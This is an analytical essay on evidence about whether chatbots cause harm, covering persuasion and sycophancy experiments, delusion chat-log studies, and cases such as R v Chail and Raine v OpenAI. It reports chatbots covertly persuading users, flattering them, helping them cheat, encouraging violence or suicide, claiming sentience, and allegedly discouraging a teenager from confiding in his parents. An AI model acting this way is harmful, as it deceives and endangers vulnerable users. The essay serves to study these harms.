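Opinions on public controversies proved harder to move. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, gave each of 266 people one of 50 topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some read a statement written by an AI model, while others debated a chatbot, which in one version had personal information about them. The participants' opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's stance moved substantially towards theirs. Both shifted more when the chatbot had personal information. If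 a user and a chatbot agree by the end of a transcript, the chatbot may therefore have adopted the user's view, which someone who reads only the end could miss.

In both experiments, the researchers chose the subject of the conversation. In ordinary use, a chatbot meant to push a view has to wait for the subject to come up or steer the conversation towards it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much difference this makes. They recruited American voters to use a custom-built chatbot for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of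 them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the eight weeks of covert persuasion (0.034). On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation moved answers by 21 percentage points and the covert persuasion by 1 point, which could easily be chance. The covert effect was small partly because basic income seldom came up. The covert chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Adjusting for this doubled the estimate to 0.068, still well below 0.36. Users whose conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.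 A passing remark seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument.

These results count against the fear that a chatbot can steadily steer people through remarks they hardly notice. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was building up. But a suicidal or furious user may raise the subject every night, so the chatbot never has to find a way to bring it up. Those conversations may resemble the open conversation more than the covert ones.

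### Approval and the willingness to apologise

The chatbot in the Chail case agreed with its user, so experiments on sycophancy match the case more closely than experiments on argument. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's good. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on its effects, with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

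People whose chatbot endorsed them rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The effects were larger when participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after endorsement. Telling participants that the reply came from a human rather than an AI made no difference to their judgements or intentions.

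The chatbot approved of something the participants had already done, so this experiment tests encouragement. The encouragement probably worked by lowering an inhibition, since people who think they are in the right feel less guilt about refusing to give in. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

The letters may have differed because flattery stopped people from apologising, because criticism prompted them to apologise, or both. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, and they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The flattering chatbot did worse than a critical one, but the experiment doesn't show whether it did worse than no conversation at all.

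### Signing, giving and cheating

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did straight after talking to an AI. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked for about seven minutes about either a neutral subject or a real petition on an issue such as nuclear weapons or pig farming. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address on the petition's website. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

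The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign, raising the rate by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when, where and how to act raised it by 21.2 points. The differences between methods were fairly small. Help with planning is hard to classify as either enabling or encouraging, because it looks like enablement but may also strengthen the person's intention to act.

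In a related experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person talked about giving with either an AI or a professional fundraiser, or talked with a chatbot about an unrelated subject. The fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another chance to donate, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

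Few participants can have planned to give away a bonus they had only just received, so the AI probably did prompt some new decisions. But most people have nothing against a well-known children's charity, and giving to one requires no change of values. Conversations about giving also don't always have this effect. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed the decision with an AI, some with another participant and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how they split the money. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, the AI had been instructed to win donations and much less money was at stake. Either difference might explain the contrast.

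Cheating for money is closer to misconduct, because many people have scruples against it. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test in which 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the number, knowing that a higher number could earn them more. Honest reports would average 3.5. People who received no advice averaged 3.98, so some were already lying. The average rose to 4.59 among people who read a short text encouraging dishonesty, written by GPT-J, an early language model. Human-written advice to lie had almost the same effect, while advice to be honest made no difference. Telling people that an AI had written the advice did not reduce the lying.

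The payment rule made lying an obvious option, so the advice is unlikely to have given many people the idea. It more likely lowered an inhibition by giving them an excuse. Among people who knew the source of the advice, those advised to lie rated lying as more justifiable (41 out of 100) than those advised to be honest did (28).

People may also cheat more with an AI that has not encouraged them. In a similar game, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. About 75% were honest when they had to give a machine explicit rules for what to report, and only about 15% when they set the machine's goal on a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating, so the other 85%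 or so include some mild cases. The dial may have lowered an inhibition by letting people profit from a lie without spelling it out.

Köbis and colleagues also asked people to write instructions in ordinary language for a human or an AI helper. In the die game, people did not ask the AI to cheat significantly more than they asked the human. In a game about declaring income for tax, the difference was about two percentage points of income. Humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although the researchers paid them to follow instructions. The AI models, which dated from 2023 and 2024, carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. An explicit ban on the particular lie made them comply less often. Here the AI made cheating easier for people who already intended to cheat, because it replaced a human accomplice who might have refused.

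### Who was already inclined to act

The petition experiments offer the best evidence on prior disposition because Hackenburg and colleagues first asked participants how much they supported the petition. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not support the petition, but it increased signing mainly among those who did. This exploratory analysis suggests that an AI can more easily get sympathetic people to act than give unsympathetic people a new intention.

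Some of the supporters who signed would not have done so without the conversation. Supporters in the comparison group were just as sympathetic on average, and fewer of them signed. Sympathy with a cause is therefore different from predisposition. If harmful acts follow the same pattern, a user's old angry messages may show that he was easier to push into acting without showing that he would have acted alone.

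Other experiments show no simple rule about who is easiest to influence. When Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued openly, it moved supporters of basic income away from the policy more than it moved opponents towards it (0.42 and 0.22 standard deviations). The covert chatbot had the larger effect on opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues also ran studies of policy debates alongside their donation experiment. After talking to an AI, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

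Cheng and colleagues found that flattery worked on people of different ages, personalities and attitudes to AI, and concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. But those traits do not show whether a person had already decided not to apologise. In Leib and colleagues' experiment, each person reported only one roll, so there was no earlier behaviour to compare it with. Some of Köbis and colleagues' participants both reported rolls themselves and delegated the task, which gives each of them their own baseline. Few experiments on harmful influence could get such a baseline, because suicide and murder, unlike small lies, cannot be repeated under different conditions.

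### From a group average to one person

A group average cannot show whether the advice caused a particular person to lie. In Leib and colleagues' die-rolling experiment, 20.7% of people who received no advice reported a six, compared with 32.4% of those who read the AI's advice to lie but didn't know who or what had written it. If everyone were honest, 16.7% would report a six. Of every 1,000 people who read the advice, about 324 would report a six: about 167 who rolled it, about 40 who would have lied without the advice, and about 117 who claimed a six because of the advice, assuming that it deterred nobody from lying.

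If the investigator knows only that someone read the advice and reported a six, the probability of necessity is 117 in 324, or 36%. If the investigator learns that the person actually rolled a lower number, it rises to 117 in 157, or about 75%. Even then, the investigator can't tell from the results which of the 157 liars would have been honest without the advice. The rates are estimates from groups of about 200 people, so the true probabilities could be quite different.

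A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. Participants in Jiang and colleagues' debates barely changed on average, but a chatbot that drove one user in 1,000 to violence and had no effect on the other 999 would also have an average effect close to zero. The average effect, whether small or large, therefore can't show whether a chatbot was responsible in a particular case.

### From small misdeeds to serious harm

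Nobody can convert 20 extra signatures per 100 people into a number of extra assaults, but the effect on serious harm is probably much smaller than the effect on the acts in the experiments. A conversation changes what people do mainly when they are already close to acting. Many people are close to signing a free petition or telling a small lie, but very few are close to burning a van. Arson also takes preparation, which gives people time to reconsider, and it can send them to prison.

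The experiments may also understate the danger. Most participants were paid volunteers who talked to an AI for minutes, whereas some users in crisis talk to one for months and keep going back because it agrees with them. Cheng and colleagues argue that the real effects of sycophancy could be far more severe than those they measured, because the 11 AI models they tested endorsed harmful actions, including deception and illegal conduct, in 47% of cases on average. That figure does not show how often people act on the approval. Velez and colleagues' weekly surveys found no evidence that influence accumulates, but they covered a policy on which few people had firm views, and most participants saw few arguments about it. The experiments therefore do not establish whether the effect on serious harm would be larger or smaller than the effects they measured.

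The decisive experiment would take people at risk of suicide or violence, give a random half of them a chatbot that encourages them to act, and count the deaths and assaults. No ethics committee could approve it, because the researchers would be causing the harm they wanted to measure. In a 2025 preprint of the sycophancy paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues say they used relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit participants' distress. Excluding vulnerable people would make an experiment on violence safer, but it would also remove many of the people the question is about.

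It would not solve the ethical problem either. In the invented example used earlier, a chatbot raised the number of violent acts from 1 to 10 in every 99,000 people not disposed to violence. Researchers would need roughly 100,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference, and about nine extra people would have to commit violent acts.

Researchers could instead give a randomly chosen group of users a more careful version of a chatbot they already use and check whether fewer of them come to harm. This would be easier to justify, although if there were strong evidence that the ordinary version was dangerous, it would be wrong to leave half the users with it. The results would show how much harm the careful version prevented, but not whether the ordinary version had created the users' intentions or had only failed to talk them out of intentions they already had.

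## Chat logs and reports from people harmed after chatbot use

The vulnerable people missing from the experiments appear in chat logs and reports that users and their families have given to researchers. These records describe real crises, some fatal, but have no comparison group. Most concern delusions, which psychiatrists define as beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence.

### How chatbots answered violent and suicidal messages

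*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came from the Human Line Project, a support group for such users, and some had already told their stories to journalists. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, it is mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

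The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing violent thoughts or claiming to be sentient. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code fitted every message, given the three messages before it. To check the model, they had three people label each of 560 messages without seeing its answers, and it matched the majority label 78% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.57. The human raters agreed with one another about as well, at 0.61 on a similar scale.

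Two researchers also read every user message the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. The chatbots responded to the confirmed messages as follows, and one response could fall under several headings.

| Chatbot's response | To suicidal thoughts | To violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
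| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

One sentence in the paper puts encouragement of violence at 17%, but its introduction and its chart both give a third.

Even a third may be too high, because the researchers checked the users' messages by hand but not all the replies. In the validation sample, the model flagged ten messages as facilitating violence and ten as facilitating self-harm, and human raters confirmed only three in each category. A flag is probably more reliable on a reply to a real threat than on a message from anywhere in the logs, but nobody has measured by how much. The label for discouraging violence was equally unreliable, so chatbots may also have discouraged violence less often than the table suggests. Only two of the 19 users wrote five or more violent messages, and only three wrote five or more suicidal ones, so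 the percentages describe very few people.

All these replies answer a thought the user had already voiced, so at worst they are encouragement or enablement. Evidence of inducement would have to come from earlier in the conversation. Whether the totals suggest any inducement depends on how accurate the model's flags are. The model flagged 179 chatbot messages as suggesting or facilitating violence, more than twice the number of violent messages from users, and the code covers suggestions to users who had expressed no wish to hurt anyone. But if only three in ten of those flags are correct, about 54 messages remain, and they no longer outnumber the violent messages from users.

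A chatbot can also contribute to an intention by encouraging the belief behind it. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote, "I will find a way to kill them." The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted to burn the company's people afterwards, do it "with her beside you". In this exchange, the chatbot encouraged a man who had already made a threat, but his grievance depended on believing that the girlfriend had been alive. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. Moore and colleagues thought, from reading the logs, that users' fears for their "conscious" chatbots fuelled delusions about AI developers. If a chatbot had persuaded this man that his girlfriend was alive, it helped to form his intention well before he voiced it.

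The logs differ in where the delusions came from. One user concluded from a chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics that they had invented a way to see into the future. Another cited articles and other people's accounts as evidence against AI sentience, but the chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something suppressed. A third asked the chatbot to disregard reality.

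### Which side drove the delusions

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested two explanations of such conversations using 19 people's logs, collected through the same support group and journalists. In one, the user and the chatbot strengthen each other's false beliefs. In the other, the chatbot only echoes the user, whose delusions would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot wrote.

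The analysis reduces each message to a yes or no: does it endorse a delusion? By the language model's count, 15.3% of the users' messages did, and 28.6% of the chatbots'. The difference doesn't settle who was leading, since a chatbot that repeated one of the user's ideas for several turns would also have the higher count. Mehta and colleagues therefore looked at the order of the messages and distinguished four paths of influence:

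- *belief reinforcement*, from the chatbot's messages to the user's later ones
- *belief mirroring*, from the user's messages to the chatbot's later ones
- *belief entrenchment*, from the user's messages to the user's own later ones
- *self-consistency maintenance*, from the chatbot's messages to its own later ones

In their statistical model, every delusional message gives a push along two of these paths, and the push fades over time. If *z* is the push that has built up along one path and *u* is the number of new delusional messages feeding it, then at each turn of the speaker under influence

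new *z* = *e*^(−λ) × (old *z* + *u*).

The decay rate λ determines how fast the push fades, and its half-life is ln 2 / λ turns. If new delusional messages arrive before the earlier ones have faded, the pushes pile up. The chance that the user's next message endorses a delusion then depends on the user's own base level (*α*) and on the pushes from the chatbot and from the user's earlier messages, each multiplied by a strength *β*:

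log-odds = *α* + *β*(chatbot) × *z*(chatbot) + *β*(user) × *z*(user).

The odds are the probability that the message endorses a delusion divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An equation of the same form predicts the chatbot's messages.

The next table gives the estimates. The two middle columns, calculated from the strengths and decay rates, show how much one delusional message multiplies the odds of another. The last column gives the average accumulated push in the real conversations, in log-odds.

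| Path | Strength *β* | Half-life in turns | Odds at the next turn | Odds at the third turn | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.70 | × 1.10 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.51 | × 1.06 | 0.24 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.13 | × 1.53 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.60 | × 1.74 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user more than tripled the odds that the chatbot's next reply would endorse a delusion, but this effect had almost disappeared by the third reply. The chatbot's effect on the user started smaller and faded more slowly. The largest cumulative effect was that of the chatbot's messages on its own later ones, which roughly tripled the odds of delusion on average. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel because it sustained the delusion after users caused the sharp rises. The chatbot's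 earlier messages influenced the users' messages about as much as the users' own earlier messages did.

To test whether the chatbot affected users, the researchers refitted the model without the path from chatbot to user. The log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits the data, fell from −128,698.67 to −130,192.91. Twice the difference gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988, with three degrees of freedom because the removed path has three parameters (its average strength, how much that strength varies between people, and its decay rate). If the path made no difference, a value above about 8 would occur only one time in twenty, so the model without the path fits much worse. But with some 181,000 user messages, even a weak effect would produce a very large statistic, so readers need the table to judge the size of the effect.

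### Why prediction falls short of proof

The comparison establishes Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger. One series of events Granger-causes another if adding the first's past to the second's own past improves predictions of the second. A chatbot that influences its user should pass this test, because causes come before their effects, but things that aren't causes can pass it too. A falling barometer helps to predict a storm, even for someone who already knows the recent weather, but doesn't cause it.

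A chatbot could pick up on a delusion that is already forming and state it before the user does, without causing it. Suppose a user who has hardly slept mentions that the neighbours have been parking in odd places, a remark too vague to count as a delusion. The chatbot replies that this looks like surveillance, and the user then writes that the neighbours are spying. In the data, the chatbot endorsed the delusion first, but the user may have been about to say the same thing. Judges had similar trouble interpreting Poehlman's emails.

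Errors in the labels could also exaggerate the chatbot's influence. Human raters confirmed only about two thirds of the user messages that the language model had flagged as delusional, and the model missed some that they would have flagged. When the model misses a delusional user message, the user's existing belief may show up in the data only when the chatbot echoes it. The model was also given the three preceding messages, so a delusional chatbot message may have made it more likely to flag the user's reply.

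Other features of the analysis could hide influence. The model resets all pushes to zero at the start of each conversation, so it counts a belief the user took from the previous night's conversation as part of the user's base level, even if a chatbot put it there. The model also leaves out refusals and corrections, so it can't show what would have happened with a careful assistant.

### What users and relatives report

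Logs rarely describe the user's life before the chatbot, so researchers have also asked the people involved. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 185 accounts submitted through the Human Line Project's website. Users wrote 95, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Pairs of clinicians coded the accounts and judged that 102 described delusions. In about half of these, the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Four of the second-hand accounts reported a suicide, and five of the 185 accounts reported harm to other people.

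Overall, 32% of the accounts mentioned a previous mental illness, and in 45% the clinicians suspected that the person had become mentally ill for the first time. Users and relatives gave very different accounts, so these figures may not mean that most of the people had been well before they used a chatbot.

| Reported in the account | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Previous psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |
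| Suspected first appearance of a new illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

Much of the difference in diagnoses arises because the second-hand survey didn't ask about them, according to a footnote. The 8.9% figure includes only people whose relatives or friends happened to mention a diagnosis, so the overall figure of 32% is probably too low. Among users reporting on themselves, more than half had a previous diagnosis.

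The figure for first illnesses is also weak. The paired clinicians often disagreed about it (kappa 0.35), and they had less reason to doubt that an illness was the first when the account didn't mention an earlier one. A new illness doesn't imply a healthy past, since someone with a long history of anxiety can become psychotic for the first time.

Relatives and users also know different things. A wife may notice that her husband has stopped seeing his friends without reading the chatbot's messages to him. This could explain why only one second-hand account described a chatbot encouraging harm. A user has read every message but may not realise their beliefs are delusional. An investigator who interviewed only relatives might conclude that a chatbot had changed a healthy person, while one who interviewed only users might find people with a psychiatric history whom a chatbot had encouraged. However,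 the two sets of accounts mostly concern different people. Morrin and colleagues suggest the second-hand cases may be more severe, and only someone else can report a user's death.

Medical records provide a partial check, because the patients didn't come forward to report a chatbot. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a medical centre in Tennessee. They found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had made their psychosis worse, according to the notes. The researchers classed the chatbot as an "amplifier" in 18 cases, meaning that it worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. It was the "object" of the delusion in six cases and a "catalyst", which brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person,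 in only three. The catalyst and amplifier categories resemble inducement and encouragement respectively, though they concern symptoms rather than acts.

Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, yet 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. A lawyer could truthfully describe many patients as either newly psychotic or previously ill. The study may have missed catalyst cases because it covered only people receiving mental health care at one centre and depended on clinicians recording chatbot involvement.

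### Would the delusions have happened anyway?

Some psychologists doubt that chatbots have created anything new. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long included books, films and new technology in their delusions. Patients have believed that the radio or, later, the television was sending them personal messages. A 1919 psychiatric paper described patients who thought an "influencing machine" was controlling them. On this view, technology supplies the content of a delusion but doesn't cause the illness, and someone who became psychotic while using ChatGPT would otherwise have had delusions about something else.

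Some cases of psychosis or mania after chatbot use must be coincidence, as with suicidal thoughts. Bergson and colleagues quote OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its users in a given week, or roughly 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, so a chatbot reply that endorses one may look terrible but leave the person no worse off than a sensible reply would have.

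The main answer to the sceptics is that a chatbot, unlike a television, replies. Carlbring and Andersson accept that this may change the risk, since a chatbot that agrees too readily can more easily collude with a delusion. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, go further and suggest that a chatbot can help to construct the delusion. It picks up the user's wording, produces endless tailored material, and agrees without checking any of it against reality. They present this "amplification spiral" as a framework for researchers to test. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, also make no causal claim, but suggest that chatbots may act on existing vulnerabilities and so shape how psychosis begins or develops.

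The flywheel result favours this reply over the strongest version of the objection, though only as far as Granger causality can. The sceptics may still be right that most of these people would have fallen ill anyway, but the content of a delusion can greatly affect what a person does. A man who was going to become psychotic anyway might have come to believe that the radio was talking to him. If a chatbot instead leads him to believe that the staff of a particular company murdered his girlfriend, he has a motive and a target for threats he might not otherwise have made.

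### Ordinary conversations on a large scale

The volunteered logs and reports can't show how common such conversations are, but AI companies can sample their own traffic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations that users had with Claude during one week in December 2025. The ratings covered three risks: distorting the user's beliefs, distorting their value judgements, and leading them to act against their own values. Anthropic's summary reports a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, and a severe risk of users acting against their own values in about 1 in 6,000.

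About 720 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.048%) contained signs that the user's beliefs had actually been distorted, and about 270 (0.018%) contained signs that their actions had been. In typical cases of distorted action, the user sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or "you made me do stupid things". These cases may be the closest in the data to acts the AI induced, although people also regret messages they fully meant to send.

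Where users' beliefs were at risk, Claude mostly validated what they already thought and rarely invented falsehoods. Most of these users sought validation and built on it, and most of the conversations escalated. Anthropic concludes that users "are not being passively manipulated" but are handing over their judgement, and that Claude goes along with this. Claude therefore seems to have encouraged these users' beliefs more than it induced them.

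However, a user who asks for validation may still be unsure of the belief. Users who thought they were being persecuted asked "am I crazy?" repeatedly, and people who ask that still have some doubt, which the chatbot's reply could strengthen or remove. This question may be the nearest equivalent in a chat log to the reluctance that courts look for in sting cases.

Users' ratings of a chatbot are least reliable when delusions are involved. In feedback sent to Anthropic, users who regretted acting on Claude's advice rated their conversations lower than usual, but those who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated theirs favourably.

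The study provides little evidence about violence because its first screening step removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent. It also examined each conversation separately, so the raters could not see what a user had believed a month earlier. They also could not see what people did after closing the app unless those people came back and mentioned it, so Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actual distortion are probably minimums.

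### Who is missing, and what they intended

People who donate their logs to a study of chatbot harm mostly believe that a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. Users whom a chatbot calmed down have no reason to take part. People who planned an assault and only wanted information have no reason to either, and their logs are more likely to end up with the police. Volunteered samples therefore probably contain too many cases that look like inducement or encouragement and too few that look like enablement. Moore and colleagues also left out logs with no sign of delusions, so everyone in their sample had both used a chatbot and developed delusions. Researchers can't use such a sample to estimate how many people would have become delusional without a chatbot, which they need to know to calculate the probability of necessity. The studies are also not fully independent, because the Human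 Line Project supplied material for both the log analyses and the 185 accounts.

Most of this evidence also concerns delusions, and few of the people with delusions threatened anyone. The 19 users wrote 27,677 messages endorsing a delusion and 82 expressing violent thoughts. The clinicians found delusions in 102 of Morrin and colleagues' accounts and harm to others in five. Most of the delusions were about conscious chatbots, divine missions or new laws of physics, which don't by themselves give anyone a reason to attack.

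Evidence that chatbots sustain delusions therefore doesn't show that they sustain an intention to kill or injure. Researchers could in principle apply the same model to violent or suicidal messages, but a few dozen messages, many from two or three people, are too few to estimate four paths of influence. People can also decide to hurt someone without being deluded. Paul may have been right that his partner cheated him, and these logs provide very little evidence about how a chatbot affects an angry man with a real grievance.

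## Lawsuits and prosecutions over chatbot-linked violence and suicide

Courts can obtain evidence that volunteered chat logs leave out, such as purchases, web searches and psychiatric reports. This evidence may show what a user was doing before the first conversation. A user who commits a crime cannot plead entrapment, since no state agent tempted them, but their earlier intentions affect their sentence and any claim against the company. In the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, the judge made detailed findings about Chail's earlier intentions. The American cases rest mostly on allegations by families and prosecutors, which the companies dispute.

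### *R v Chail*: a plan older than the chatbot

Chail pleaded guilty in February 2023 to attempting to injure or alarm the Queen, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. His state of mind still mattered to the sentence, so the judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence before delivering *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023). Judging by the dates, the chatbot became involved late in the events leading to the offences.

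| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early 2021 | Chail forms a plan to kill the Queen, as he later told a psychiatrist |
| February to April 2021 | He applies to the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police, in some cases to get closer to her |
| September 2021 | He searches online for "Sandringham Christmas" |
| 9 November 2021 | He buys a crossbow |
| 2 December 2021 | He joins Replika and creates a companion called Sarai |
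| 5 December 2021 | He tells Sarai that he is an assassin |
| 11 December 2021 | Sarai tells him that his purpose is to live |
| 17 December 2021 | He tells Sarai that his purpose is to assassinate the Queen |
| 22 December 2021 | He asks whether he could act earlier than planned, and Sarai reassures him |
| 25 December 2021 | Police arrest him in the grounds of Windsor Castle |

Chail bought the crossbow three weeks before he joined Replika, and by then his plan was months old. Gizmodo reported that prosecutors thought he had not decided to act until he shared his thoughts with Sarai, but that is hard to reconcile with the earlier purchase. The dated records are more reliable than Chail's journal, in which he claimed that he had been planning since his school days. He also wrote there that he would remove the parts where he was lying, and one psychiatrist suspected that he had altered entries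 to make the plan look older.

Hilliard thought Chail became psychotic in September 2021 at the earliest, and found that he had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill. He also had it before he began using the app, so under the subjective test he would count as predisposed before Sarai influenced him.

Sarai may still have strengthened his resolve. BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reports that they exchanged more than 5,000 messages, or over 200 a day. Two psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic, but both thought the chatbot could have affected him. One believed that loneliness and depression had made him especially vulnerable to its encouragement, and the other thought its supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions.

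*The AI Criminal Mastermind* says the judge, Hilliard, found that this encouragement was part of the reason Chail went ahead. Hilliard's remarks, however, attribute that point to the psychiatrists. Hilliard himself gave weight to Chail's delusion that Sarai was a real entity whom he would join after death. Chail had told one psychiatrist that this reunion was quite a big motive. Hilliard reduced the sentence for mental disorder, but not separately for anything the chatbot wrote. He imposed nine years' custody with a further five years on licence.

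Sarai also seems to have helped end the attack. Chail told police that he gave himself up because, while hiding in the castle grounds, he remembered Sarai saying that his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted this. A transcript that stopped at "very wise" would omit Sarai's part in his surrender. Without the app, Chail might have been less willing to die, or he might have stayed in hiding until he saw his target. Nobody can tell which effect was larger.

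### How an earlier intention affects a claim against a company

When families sue a chatbot company, American courts apply several older rules, and the user's earlier intention affects each rule differently. The families don't have to show that the company entrapped anyone.

| Rule | What it means | Effect of an earlier intention |
|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | The harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct | Weakens the claim |
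| Substantial factor | The conduct contributed to the harm in more than a trivial way | Usually weakens the claim |
| Superseding cause | A later, independent act can end the defendant's responsibility | Weakens the claim if the intention was hidden |
| Foreseeability | A careful company would have expected this general kind of harm | Strengthens the claim if the company could see the intention |
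| Taking the victim as found | A wrongdoer pays for all the harm to a fragile victim, even if a sturdier person would have suffered less | Stops the company from relying on the victim's fragility alone |
| Aiding and abetting | The defendant knowingly gave substantial help to someone else's wrong | Gives no defence, since the rule assumes that someone else meant to act |
| Incitement | Speech loses its protection if its speaker means it to produce imminent crime and it probably will | Can make the crime more likely, but does not show what the speaker meant |

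Despite their different names, the two causation tests overlap. California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor broadly, but can add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Florida's instruction combines the two tests. A family therefore usually has to persuade a jury that the death would probably not have happened without the company's wrongful conduct, which corresponds to a probability of necessity above 50%.

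The choice of baseline can decide such a case. In the invented figures from earlier, the chatbot accounted for 17% of the harms among disposed users compared with no AI, and 50% compared with a careful assistant. The family would lose on the first comparison. On the second, it would be exactly at the threshold, and would win if the careful assistant had prevented one more of the 60 harms. Jurors rarely reason from percentages like these, but lawyers on each side still have strong reasons to argue about what the company should have built.

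### Suicide: *Raine* and *Garcia*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon confided suicidal thoughts to it. By their count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. They also allege it gave him information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations.

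In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It relied heavily on prior disposition, arguing that Adam had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. It also argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use and got around the chatbot's safeguards. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI had ignored the messages that discouraged Adam from confiding in his parents.

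Years of suicidal thoughts do make it more likely that Adam would have died even without ChatGPT. But he had survived those years, and most people who have such thoughts do not kill themselves. If the family quotes him accurately, his wish that someone would find the sign and stop him suggests that he was still wavering. That supports OpenAI's defence much less than a date and a settled plan would.

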